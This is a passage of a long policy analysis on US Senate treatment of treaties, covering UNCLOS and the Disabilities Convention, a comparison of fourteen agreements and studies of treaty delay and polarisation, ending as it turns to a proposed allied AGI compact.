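In 2012, two years after the New START vote, Republican senators stopped two other treaties that Barack Obama wanted. By July, 34 of them had said they would oppose the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), enough to defeat it, and the Senate never voted on it. In December the Senate rejected the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, although senators favored it 61 to 38. Of the two treaties, only UNCLOS would have limited the United States much.

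### What the Law of the Sea Convention does

UNCLOS covers almost every use of the ocean. By January 2026, 170 countries and the European Union had ratified it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026). A coastal country controls the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, but must let foreign ships pass through peacefully. Out to 200 nautical miles, it alone has the right to the fish, oil and minerals, while other countries' ships and aircraft may still move freely. If its continental shelf extends further, it can also claim the oil, gas and minerals there. These rules suit the United States, which has long coastlines and a navy that operates worldwide.

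Part XI of the convention covers the seabed beyond any country's control and treats its minerals as "the common heritage of mankind". Companies are mainly interested in nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt and manganese. To mine them under the convention, a company needs sponsorship from a member country and a contract with the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. Every member country belongs to the Authority's assembly, but a council of 36 makes most of the detailed decisions.

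The Authority is also supposed to receive money from oil and gas on the outer shelf. Under Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site beyond 200 nautical miles. In the sixth year it pays 1 percent of the value of the site's production, and the rate then rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent. The Authority shares the money among member countries.

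### Reagan's objections and the 1994 agreement

A UN conference adopted the Law of the Sea Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and on 9 July Ronald Reagan announced that he would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library 1982), he praised the rules on navigation and accepted most of the rest. He objected to the rules on deep seabed mining, although he acknowledged that metal prices did not yet justify such mining and that nobody knew when they would.

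Several other industrial countries also refused to join unless Part XI changed. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), adopted that July, overrode much of that part and addressed almost every point on Reagan's list.

| Reagan's objection in 1982 | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| The rules would discourage mining | No limits on production; payments to the Authority in line with those for mining on land; no duty to finance the Authority's own mining company |
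| The United States lacked a fair say | A reserved council seat, and blocking power for groups of members |
| Amendments could bind the United States without its approval | Changes to Part XI need consensus in the council |
| Companies would have to hand over technology, and national liberation movements might share the benefits | Buyers must seek technology on commercial terms; sharing revenue needs consensus in the council |
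| Future miners had no assured access | The council must approve an application its experts recommend, unless two thirds of its members, including a majority in every group, vote against |

The agreement reserves a council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, in November 1994. That country is the United States, though the agreement doesn't name it. Because the date is fixed, China could not take the seat by outgrowing the American economy.

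Ken Adelman, who had lobbied allies against the convention for Reagan, later supported it. In a passage quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, he wrote that the United States would have a permanent seat on the council "and thus has veto power". The United States could veto a decision alone only where the convention requires consensus, but those decisions include the rules for mining, the division of revenue and any change to Part XI, the ones Reagan had worried about most. Most of the other important decisions need two thirds of the council, and fail if a majority in any one group of members opposes them. The American seat is in a group of four, so the United States would need two partners to block a decision that way.

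### Why critics were not satisfied

The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that seabed mining was never Reagan's only objection. His 1982 statement fits the supporters' reading better, since all five problems it lists concern mining. But opponents concentrated on two other parts of the convention, which the 1994 agreement did not change.

One objection was to the payments on offshore oil. Groves (2012), a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, told the Foreign Relations Committee in *Prepared statement of Steven Groves* that these would probably total tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars over time. He objected that some of the money could go to governments such as Cuba's and Sudan's. An example from the testimony, reproduced in UNCLOS Debate's *UNCLOS obligates member nations to pay upwards of 7% in royalties*, uses the 12.5 percent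 royalty that companies paid the Treasury on most active leases on the outer shelf. From the twelfth year of production, the Treasury would pass 7 percentage points of that royalty to the Authority and keep 5.5.

The arithmetic is right, and the United States could not have used its seat on the council to avoid this cost. It could have blocked a plan to send the money to Cuba, but it would still have owed the money. How much the Treasury would lose depends on whether companies would drill that far out without the treaty. If they would invest only once other countries had recognised the American claim, the payments would come out of income the Treasury would not otherwise have had.

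The other complaint was about compulsory dispute settlement. Members may exclude disputes over military activities, but the senators who opposed the treaty in 2012 worried that this exception might not cover law enforcement, business operations or "nonmilitary activities performed aboard military vessels" (Kyl, Inhofe and colleagues, in *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate*).

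### Thirty-four signatures

Bill Clinton sent the convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate in October 1994, but the Foreign Relations Committee held no hearings on them until 2003. On 25 February 2004 the committee voted 19 to 0 to recommend consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.N. Law of the Sea Convention and the United States*. The full Senate never took up the treaty, which went back to the committee at the end of the year.

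George W. Bush's administration also wanted to join the treaty. Bellinger recalls in *Testimony of John B. Bellinger III* (2012) that he testified in favor in September 2007, alongside the deputy secretaries of state and defense. The committee approved the treaty again that October, by 17 to 4. This time Republican leaders were already collecting signatures for a letter of opposition, and Jim DeMint of South Carolina told The Washington Times (2007) that they had "a good shot of getting 34 on it". The Senate again took no action on the treaty.

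John Kerry, who chaired the committee under Obama, tried once more in 2012 and planned a vote after the November elections. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, testified jointly with the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four admirals and two generals also urged senators to consent. Business groups followed on 28 June. Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, said the treaty would help American companies drill in the Arctic, and noted that Canada, Russia and Norway already sat on the Authority's council (Oil & Gas Journal's *US should ratify Law of the Sea treaty, Senate panel told* (2012)). Thomas J. Donohue testified for the US Chamber of Commerce (*Testimony of Thomas J. Donohue* (2012)).

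DeMint's new letter gathered 31 signatures, including that of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader. Johnny Isakson of Georgia, who had voted for New START, became the 32nd opponent. On 16 July Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire brought the total to 34. The Associated Press' *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* described both as possible running mates for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate. The two senators wrote that the United States would be binding itself to "yet-unknown requirements and liabilities", and added in a press release, reprinted in Thurber's Thoughts' *Senators Portman and Ayotte Sink Law Of The Sea Treaty* (2012), that "no international organization owns the seas".

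Kerry's spokeswoman replied that the letters were "just a snapshot" taken in the middle of an election campaign. She had a point, but a public pledge is hard for a senator to take back. Pledging is also much easier than voting, because the senator doesn't have to sit through a debate or consider amendments. The 34 senators committed themselves before the committee had voted on any conditions that year. In 1997, senators negotiated conditions for the chemical weapons treaty before voting on it.

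Industry's support also mattered less than it had in 1997. Chemical companies had stood to lose sales after a fixed date, while oil companies only hoped for future business on the outer shelf. In Groves's example, the payments to the Authority came out of the Treasury's royalties, so the companies' support did little to answer that objection.

### Following the rules from outside

Opponents could also say that the United States already had most of what the treaty offered. Since Reagan's time it has followed nearly all the convention's rules except those on deep seabed mining. The government treats much of the text as customary law, which binds countries because they generally follow it and regard it as obligatory. American statutes on coastal waters, navigation and marine life also largely match the convention. In 1996 the Senate was able to consent to a separate agreement on fish stocks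 that puts part of UNCLOS into effect, because countries could join it without joining UNCLOS.

This arrangement works well for navigation, where customary law is long established and the US Navy can assert American rights itself, but badly for mining, where the rules depend on the Authority awarding contracts. The United States may attend the Authority's meetings as an observer, but it has no vote and cannot sponsor a company for a contract.

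Congress had passed its own law in 1980, meant to apply until the United States joined an international system. The law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin now holds the two that remain. In 2021 the Authority closed part of one of these areas to mining by its members, to protect the environment. NOAA warned in 2017 that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally", as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) notes.

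Donald Trump revived the 1980 law on 24 April 2025, when he told NOAA in *Executive Order 14285* (Trump, 2025) to speed up both exploration licences and mining permits for the international seabed. The order doesn't mention UNCLOS or the Authority, but in it Trump asked officials to study an "international benefit-sharing mechanism" for such mining, which is one of the things the Authority was set up to provide. The Authority replied that it alone had the power to regulate mining there.

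In January 2026 NOAA let companies seek approval for exploration and mining in a single application. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was the first to do so. Its application covers parts of the seabed where two of the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Those two subsidiaries have sued the Authority, in the first such case to come before the international tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

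In May, NOAA certified one of the company's exploration applications, a step that comes before a licence. On 30 September two conservation groups sued, arguing that NOAA had unlawfully withheld the supporting documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). As of mid-November NOAA had never issued a commercial mining permit. The company expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

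Critics of the order say it endangers the rights the United States has enjoyed without joining the convention. Coalter Lathrop, an international lawyer, told Duke Law (2026) that going around the Authority would undermine the legal system behind American claims to navigation, fisheries, oil and undersea cables. CSIS's *The Risks of U.S. Deep-Sea Mining* warns that China and others could use the precedent to rewrite rules they dislike. These are predictions, but the American position does have a real weakness. The United States relies on customary law and needs other countries to keep following it, yet it is now ignoring the part of the bargain that many poorer countries cared about most.

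Mining outside the treaty may also face practical obstacles. Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, doubts that insurers and foreign companies will take part while its legality is uncertain. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that even outside the treaty, customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess the environmental effects before mining begins. These duties would be hard to enforce because, as the Environmental Law Institute points out, the United States has withdrawn from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and is unlikely to agree to arbitration.

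The Authority's slowness gives the administration a better argument. More than thirty years after the 1994 agreement, the council still has no rules for commercial mining, and in July 2026 it postponed them again (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). But American membership might have helped, because under the agreement a member country whose company wants to mine can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must consider the company's application anyway.

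A few senators still want the United States to join the treaty. Hirono, Murkowski and colleagues (2025) proposed a resolution, *Calling upon the Senate to give its advice and consent*, and three of its seven sponsors were Republicans.

This history is worrying for America's allies because other governments changed the treaty to suit the United States and reserved a seat for it, yet the United States did not sign the convention itself. Satisfying President Reagan's objections did not commit the senators who held office thirty years later. Countries negotiating an AGI compact could make similar concessions to one administration and find that a later Senate had different objections.

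### The Disabilities Convention

The UN adopted the Disabilities Convention in 2006 and Obama signed it in 2009. It closely follows the Americans with Disabilities Act, the 1990 law that bans discrimination against disabled people. The resolution of ratification included reservations meant to keep the treaty from requiring anything of the United States that American law did not already require. A committee of experts reviews each member country's record and recommends changes, but cannot order them.

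By December 2012, 126 countries had ratified the Disabilities Convention. Bob Dole, who was disabled by wounds from the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. John McCain, who had been injured in Vietnam, also supported it. On 4 December, the treaty fell five votes short of the two thirds it needed. All 38 senators who voted against it were Republicans, and eight Republicans voted in favour, according to The Washington Times (2012).

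Mike Lee of Utah feared that the UN committee, or some body acting on its advice, might decide that home-schooling was not in a disabled child's best interests and overrule the parents. Groves objected that the committee's members included experts from China, Qatar, Bangladesh and Tunisia. He thought Congress and American interest groups were better placed to judge American policy. Some opponents worried about the phrase "sexual and reproductive" health, because similar committees had cited such language when pressing countries to relax their abortion laws. Marco Rubio proposed an amendment to rule out any new right to abortion, but Democrats defeated it (C-FAM's *Senate Rejects Controversial Disability Treaty*).

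Kerry answered that the committee's recommendations would "have no legal effect in our state or federal courts". C-Fam, a group that opposed the treaty, had given senators examples of American judges citing UN treaties in decisions that changed state law. This was the opponents' best evidence, since a judge can find a treaty persuasive without being bound by it. But judges can also cite treaties the United States hasn't ratified, as the Supreme Court did in 2005 when it mentioned the Convention on the Rights of the Child in its decision to end the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. Ratifying a treaty might give such citations a little more weight, but it is hard to see how it would let a UN committee stop an American parent from teaching a child at home.

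The Press Herald reported that Republicans also complained about voting on a treaty between an election and the start of a new Congress. Thirteen Republicans had voted for New START in such a session in 2010, so the timing was probably not decisive for many. Reid promised another vote on the Disabilities Convention, but three of its Republican supporters were about to leave office, and the Senate has not voted on it again.

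### Why a treaty that cost so little still failed

The reservations that reduced what the treaty required of the United States also made it less useful at home. DeMint said it would "do nothing to improve the rights of Americans in the United States", and supporters more or less agreed, since they kept promising that it would not change American law. They argued instead that it would give the United States more influence over how other countries treated disabled people. The argument was reasonable, but the benefit was distant and went mostly to foreigners. Senators could vote no without giving up a direct benefit to the United States, such as inspections of Russian missiles or sales of American chemicals.

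In 2012, opponents of the Disabilities Convention also worried less about what it required than about how others might later interpret it. A reservation can state exactly what the United States is obliged to do, but it does little to reassure a senator who expects foreign experts or American judges to ignore it. Portman and Ayotte had made a similar complaint about UNCLOS, with more reason, because the Seabed Authority can make binding rules. Opponents of the World Court in 1935 had likewise not been reassured by how little the court could require. An AGI compact would face the same objection if its board could write new rules after the Senate had voted, even if its initial terms required very little of the United States.

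Still, the vote doesn't show that limiting a treaty's obligations is pointless. The Senate consented to the Genocide Convention, another UN human rights treaty, with a reservation that limited US commitments under it. The Disabilities Convention won 61 votes, and would surely have won fewer if it had imposed more obligations. Supporters needed five more Republicans, but by then they had almost no obligations left to remove.

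## What separates the agreements that passed from those that failed

The table compares fourteen agreements that limited, or would have limited, American freedom of action. Congress approved seven, six failed, and the Quebec Agreement took effect without a vote. "Rival" means a hostile power that the agreement would have limited or deterred, and a dash means there is little evidence on that point.

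| Agreement | Sovereignty cost | US veto or blocking power | Rival | Military and industry | Opposition leaders | Side payments | Exit clause | Route and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919–20 | Duty to protect members | Yes, except in its own disputes | Germany, already defeated | – | No senators at the talks | Wilson refused Lodge's terms | Two years' notice | Treaty; failed 49–35 |
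| World Court, 1935 | Court rulings | Yes, case by case | None | – | Three Republican presidents had backed it | Late concessions | Yes | Treaty; failed 52–36 |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | British veto over the bomb | No | None | – | Not told of the veto | None | None | Sole executive agreement; veto ended in 1948 |
| Bretton Woods, 1945 | Limits on changing the dollar's value | Over quotas | None | – | – | Congress kept some decisions | Yes | Statute; passed 61–16 |
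| UN Charter, 1945 | Security Council orders | Yes | None; the Soviet Union had a veto too | – | Vandenberg helped to negotiate | Promise of a vote on troops | None | Treaty; passed 89–2 |
| International Trade Organization, 1948–50 | Trade rules, one vote per country | No | None | Many business groups against | – | – | Yes | Joint resolution; never left a House committee |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Duty to help an attacked ally | Each ally chooses its response | Soviet Union | – | Vandenberg set terms in advance | Wording on Congress's war powers | Only after twenty years | Treaty; passed 82–13 |
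| Intelsat, 1962–64 | Shared control, no competing systems | Yes, until 1973 | Soviet Union, indirectly | Telephone companies got half of Comsat | – | – | Three months' notice | Statute; passed 66–11 |
| WTO, 1994 | Binding rulings | No | None | – | Dole bargained | Promised review commission | Yes | Statute; passed 76–24 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Foreign inspection | No, but a later law lets the president refuse | Russia and others | Both in favour | Helms and Lott bargained, Dole endorsed | 28 conditions and other concessions | Yes | Treaty; passed 74–26 |
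| Test ban, 1999 | Permanent ban on tests | No | Russia and China | Joint Chiefs in favour, laboratory directors cautious | Hardly any bargaining | Six existing safeguards | Yes | Treaty; failed 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | Arms limits and inspection | No outside board | Russia | Military in favour | Corker and Lugar for, Kyl against | Money for nuclear weapons | Yes | Treaty; passed 71–26 |
| Law of the Sea, 1994–2012 | Payments and compulsory settlement of disputes | Over the main seabed rules | Russia and China, already members | Both in favour | Bush for, McConnell against | Mining rules rewritten in 1994 | Yes | Treaty; no vote |
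| Disabilities Convention, 2012 | Review by foreign experts | Experts can only advise | None | – | Dole and McCain for | Reservations | Yes | Treaty; failed 61–38 |

### Five conditions that recur in the successes

Exit clauses do not separate the agreements that passed from those that failed. All six failed agreements let members leave. The Senate approved the UN Charter, which has no exit clause, with only two votes against, and it approved the North Atlantic Treaty, which barred members from leaving for twenty years.

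A US veto does not separate the agreements that passed from those that failed either. The United States could have blocked most of the League Council's decisions and the mining rules that critics of the Law of the Sea Convention (UNCLOS) feared, and the World Court could not hear a case involving the United States without its consent. All three agreements still failed. The Senate approved the WTO agreement with 76 votes, even though the WTO can rule against the United States without its consent.

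Five other conditions come up repeatedly in the successes:

- Refusing would have cost the United States something fairly soon. Without New START it had no inspectors in Russia, and outside the chemical weapons treaty its companies would have lost sales.
- Leading members of the other party, or known sceptics, helped to write the text or the conditions. Vandenberg did this in the 1940s, and Dole and Helms did it in the 1990s.
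- The president gave these people much of what they asked for, in wording, money or promises.
- American officials kept control of the decisions that legislators cared about most, such as whether to go to war.
- The people who would have to live with the agreement supported it, especially military commanders and the companies facing inspection.

The chemical weapons treaty had all five. The other successes had some of them, though there is too little evidence to score Bretton Woods and Intelsat properly.

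The two groups seem to differ most in what the United States stood to lose by refusing. In nearly every failure, it already had a tolerable substitute. Presidents had long sent disputes to arbitration without the World Court. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was already operating when Congress ignored the International Trade Organization. The moratorium on nuclear tests survived the defeat of the test ban, customary law covered most of what UNCLOS offered, and the Disabilities Convention closely followed an American law. The League fits this pattern less well, because in March 1920 the country was still technically at war with Germany and nobody knew what would replace the treaty. The WTO also fits less well, because the Senate approved it even though the United States already belonged to an older trade arrangement.

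### Testing the conditions against the failures

The League failed mainly on the third condition, the president's willingness to make concessions. A majority of senators supported membership with reservations, but Wilson told Democrats to vote against it. Presidents of both parties backed joining the World Court, and membership would have required very little of the United States, but senators lost nothing by refusing. They also lost nothing by rejecting the Disabilities Convention.

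Military support is a poor predictor of passage. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban, New START and UNCLOS, but only two of the four passed. The test ban's supporters had the backing of generals and Nobel laureates but no deal with Republican leaders. Bower (2008) likewise attributes the test ban's defeat to the failure to build a coalition for it.

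UNCLOS is the hardest case to explain with this list, and it shows that an agreement can meet most of the conditions and still fail. The navy, the oil industry and a Republican president supported it, and its text had been renegotiated. But the US faced no pressing harm from staying out, and by 2012 the Republican leader in the Senate opposed it.

In 2004, the Foreign Relations Committee backed UNCLOS 19 to 0, but the full Senate did not act. The opposition in 2012 does not explain that earlier inaction. Hathaway (2008) attributes the long delay to a "small but determined opposition". But a small group cannot outvote two thirds of the Senate, so the majority must have had some reason to let the opponents win.

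### The price of Senate time

Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, think treaties stall because they take up Senate time. Even a few opponents can drag out a debate, and Senate leaders usually prefer to spend the time on domestic laws that voters will notice. A treaty can therefore stall even when more than two thirds of senators support it, and they say UNCLOS sometimes had that much support. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, likewise said in 2009 that leaders of both parties were reluctant to force votes on treaties because the debates would crowd out subjects with more appeal at home.

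To test the idea, Kelley and Pevehouse assembled 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed since 1945 and that were awaiting action in 1967 or later. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average. About a quarter of the 352 never completed the process. The study analysed the president's delay and the Senate's delay separately. It used survival models, which estimate how long a step takes and what delays it, and which include treaties still waiting.

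Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents wait longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party is strong in Congress. The wait was nearly 25 percent longer when the party's share of seats was one standard deviation higher. They argue that a president with many allies in Congress has a rare chance to pass domestic laws and does not want to use it on treaties.

A simpler comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. In years when the president's party held a majority, presidents sent the Senate about 16 percent of the treaties awaiting submission, compared with 20 percent in other years. A gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in fifteen.

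In the Senate, the study found three further delays:

- Treaties moved about 40 percent more slowly in years without a presidential election, when the Senate has more chance of passing laws. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years.
- Treaties that needed a further law to carry them out took about 40 percent longer. The delay grew as the president's party gained seats.
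- Human rights treaties waited more than fifteen years longer than environmental ones.

The study also converts these percentages into years, and estimates that needing a law adds six years to the typical wait. That figure is misleading for most treaties because the model's baseline is a human rights treaty under a Republican president, and those are unusually slow, so the percentages are a better guide.

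These results reflect the competition for the Senate's time, which the famous cases hide because any treaty that led to a historic floor fight had already secured floor time. They also suggest that needing implementing legislation, as any AGI compact would, hurts a treaty's chances. But most of the 352 treaties were obscure, and the data leave out agreements made by statute and bilateral treaties such as New START.

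### Conservative senators, committee chairs and the choice of route

Other political scientists have measured how much the views of individual senators matter, usually by scoring each member of Congress from liberal to conservative based on their votes. *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements* (Krutz and Peake 2009) used such scores in a survival model. As Kelley and Pevehouse report, it found that either a third of the senators or the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee can block a treaty, depending on how conservative they are. Kelley and Pevehouse's own data support the finding about the chairman, since a chairman one standard deviation more conservative lengthened the Senate's delay by nearly 40 percent.

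This fits the Clinton administration's experience with Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee from 1995 to 2001. It also suggests that a treaty's supporters should worry about the committee chair as well as the 34 senators who could vote it down.

*Policymaking Through Advice and Consent* (Auerswald and Maltzman, 2003) examines the conditions the Senate attaches to treaties rather than delays. According to Kelley and Pevehouse, it found that conservative senators were more likely to add reservations. The League, the Genocide Convention and the chemical weapons treaty are consistent with this pattern, though a senator may add a reservation to improve a treaty or in the hope of sinking it.

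Krutz and Peake think presidents use executive agreements so much more often than treaties mostly to cope with a growing volume of diplomacy. They find that most major commitments still went to the Senate. The fourteen cases are roughly consistent with that finding, since nine of them were pursued as treaties.

The government is not entirely free to choose the route. A State Department treaty official told Kelley and Pevehouse that the government usually settles the form of an agreement when negotiations begin and does not change it midway. They also cite Hathaway's finding that the customary division of subjects between the routes has no "identifiable, rational basis". If custom determines the route, the good record of statutes in the table may be due as much to their subjects, trade and finance, as to the advantages of an ordinary law.

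### Why some presidents pay more for the same treaty

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists fifteen major arms control agreements that included the Soviet Union or Russia. Republican presidents signed nine. All nine won approval, and none drew more than six votes against in the Senate, although two waited at least fourteen years. Democratic presidents signed the other six. Two of those failed, and three of the remaining four drew at least fifteen votes against.

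The difference is suggestive but could easily be luck. If the two failures had been distributed at random among the fifteen agreements, both would have come under Democratic presidents one time in seven.

The study's explanation is that senators know less than the president about whether a rival will keep its word, so they have to judge partly by who is asking. Its formal model gives every politician a payoff:

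U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains to spend at home. The fraction is the American share of influence abroad, and g is how much the politician values that influence, so g is higher for a hawk than for a dove.

This creates a problem for doves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States spends 15 percent and the rival 10 percent, and a treaty would cut both by a third. A hawk with a g of 0.9 starts with a payoff of 1.39, which rises to 1.44 if the rival complies and falls to 1.35 if it cheats. A dove with a g of 0.4 starts at 1.09, which rises to 1.14 if the rival complies and 1.10 if it cheats. A hawkish president would therefore sign only if the rival seemed trustworthy, so senators can treat the signature as evidence that it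 is. A dovish president would sign either way, so senators learn nothing about the rival from the signature.

A dovish president can solve this by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject and whom other senators trust. That senator will want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would have demanded much more to support a dangerous treaty.

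In 1972 Richard Nixon won Senate approval of the first strategic arms agreements by 88 to 2, after promising new weapons, most of which he already wanted. Jimmy Carter signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, a Democrat with a reputation for expertise on defence, asked him to increase military spending by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had planned. Carter agreed to about 4 percent on 12 December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on the treaty.

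In the other pair, George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously, even though John Kerry called it "flimsy". New START set a similar kind of limit, but Barack Obama had to promise about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation to get it approved. His officials first focused on satisfying Senator Jon Kyl and had at least thirty exchanges with him. When Kyl withdrew his support in November 2010, they turned to Senator Bob Corker and kept the same package.

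The treaties in these pairs differed in more than the president's party. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, and New START gave senators new inspection rules to examine, whereas Bush's treaty had relied on existing ones. SALT II also shows the limits of side payments, because no reasonable amount of defence spending could have made up for the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Kreps and colleagues expect specialists to matter in other technical subjects, such as climate change and trade. They add that trade involves many more interest groups, each of which may want its own concession.

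### Polarisation and the decline in treaties

The United States now joins far fewer treaties than it did in the 1990s. Buys (2014), in *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, counted a record 105 multilateral treaties joined between 1990 and 1999 and 62 between 2000 and 2009, the fewest since the 1960s. Signatures fell as well. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the government signed at least four multilateral treaties every year until 2003, but only one in each of three later years and none in 2008.

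Growing hostility between the parties is an obvious possible explanation. In the model used by Kreps and colleagues, polarisation raises the side payments a dovish president must offer and reduces the cuts a treaty can make. Some presidents will decide that they would have to concede too much and use an executive agreement instead. The model also implies that a senator who opposes a treaty to deny the president a victory will vote exactly like one who sincerely thinks it unsafe. Roll calls alone therefore cannot settle old arguments about motive, including the one about Henry Cabot Lodge.

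*Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (Peake, 2023) makes the fullest case that polarisation is to blame. It examines how many treaties presidents sent to each Senate, how long the Foreign Relations Committee took over them and which ones stalled, as well as 3,045 published executive agreements from George W. Bush's second term through Donald Trump's first. According to a review by Pop-Lazić (2023), *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy*, Peake found that multilateral treaties had become especially unlikely to win approval and that presidents were relying more often on their own authority.

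The United States now makes many international promises that are not legally binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* points out that later presidents can leave such agreements more easily, which makes the United States look less reliable.

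Obama's first years are harder to explain by polarisation alone. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) found in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* that he used executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but treaties far less often, while his own party controlled the Senate. Republican resistance may have discouraged him. The theory about Senate time would also predict this, since Obama had a large majority and an ambitious domestic programme. The two explanations are compatible, because a hostile minority makes a treaty take up more floor time.

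The Senate has still approved some treaties despite polarisation. In 2022 it approved the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO, and also the Kigali Amendment, a climate agreement on refrigerant gases that American manufacturers supported. Both had supporters outside the president's party. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) suggests that timing can also help, because holding the New START vote after the 2010 elections gave a few moderate Republicans political cover. But the Disabilities Convention failed even though it also came up just after an election.

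### Kyoto and the treaties that never reached a vote

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. Governments were about to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions. The resolution stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries took on commitments over the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

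The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emissions limits only for developed countries. Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate never debated or voted on a resolution of ratification, so Kyoto does not appear in any count of treaties the Senate has rejected.

The treaties that reach a Senate vote are a biased sample, because presidents mostly submit treaties they expect the Senate to approve and Senate leaders mostly schedule votes they expect to win. This selection bias helps to explain the Senate's approval rate of nearly 99 percent. Among the multilateral treaties that Kelley and Pevehouse studied, about three quarters of those signed were eventually ratified. Even that lower rate overstates how often agreements succeed, since it leaves out those that presidents declined to sign or never tried to negotiate.

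Presidents withhold treaties for other reasons too. As a senator, Obama joined a letter urging Bush to submit a tobacco control treaty that the United States had signed, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it either. Sometimes a treaty's opponents pressure the president directly. In 1995 Helms and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution asking Clinton not to send the Senate the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

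Selection also distorts comparisons among the treaties that do reach a vote. Presidents offer large side payments when they expect a close result, so a simple count could make the payments look useless or even harmful. Bush offered almost none in 2003 and won a unanimous vote, while Obama offered large ones and got 71 votes. The sensible comparison is between those 71 votes and the number Obama would have got without side payments, which nobody can observe.

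The Senate set out its terms before the treaty was concluded in both the Vandenberg Resolution of 1948 and the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The negotiators of the North Atlantic Treaty followed those terms. The negotiators at Kyoto did not meet the Senate's main demand, and Clinton did not risk a vote. That demand concerned countries that would be exempt from the limits, including China, so it supports the idea that senators care whether an agreement binds a competitor.

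### How much fourteen cases can support

Fourteen cases are too few to show how much any one condition raises the chance of approval. Even if each of the table's seven features were a yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the agreements could fill at most 14 of them. The cases are also not independent, because Helms, Dole, Lugar and Kyl each influenced several of the votes.

Hindsight can also bias these comparisons. For example, one could say opposition leaders were "involved" in UNCLOS because Bush supported it, or that they were not because McConnell refused to, and knowing the result makes it easy to choose the answer that fits. The claim that failed agreements had tolerable substitutes is suspect for the same reason, since supporters of each one argued at the time that staying out would harm US interests.

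However, a few cases are enough to refute a general rule. Congress approved the WTO agreement, so it has accepted binding decisions that the United States cannot veto. The Senate has not approved UNCLOS even though the military and business support it, so their support does not guarantee approval.

The most useful evidence comes from comparisons in which the outcome changed but little else did. For example, seven Republicans opposed the test ban but supported New START, a difference that party cannot explain. The Senate also responded in opposite ways to the World Court and its successor, which cannot be explained by how much sovereignty the US would give up.

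## What an allied AGI compact would ask of the United States

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is detailed enough to compare clause by clause with agreements that Congress and the Senate have already faced. It consists of a summary that gives reasons for each choice and a draft treaty in plain English. The two do not match, and some of the largest US concessions appear only in the summary. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes the central idea as giving allies influence over a few important decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

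### What the nine founders would accept

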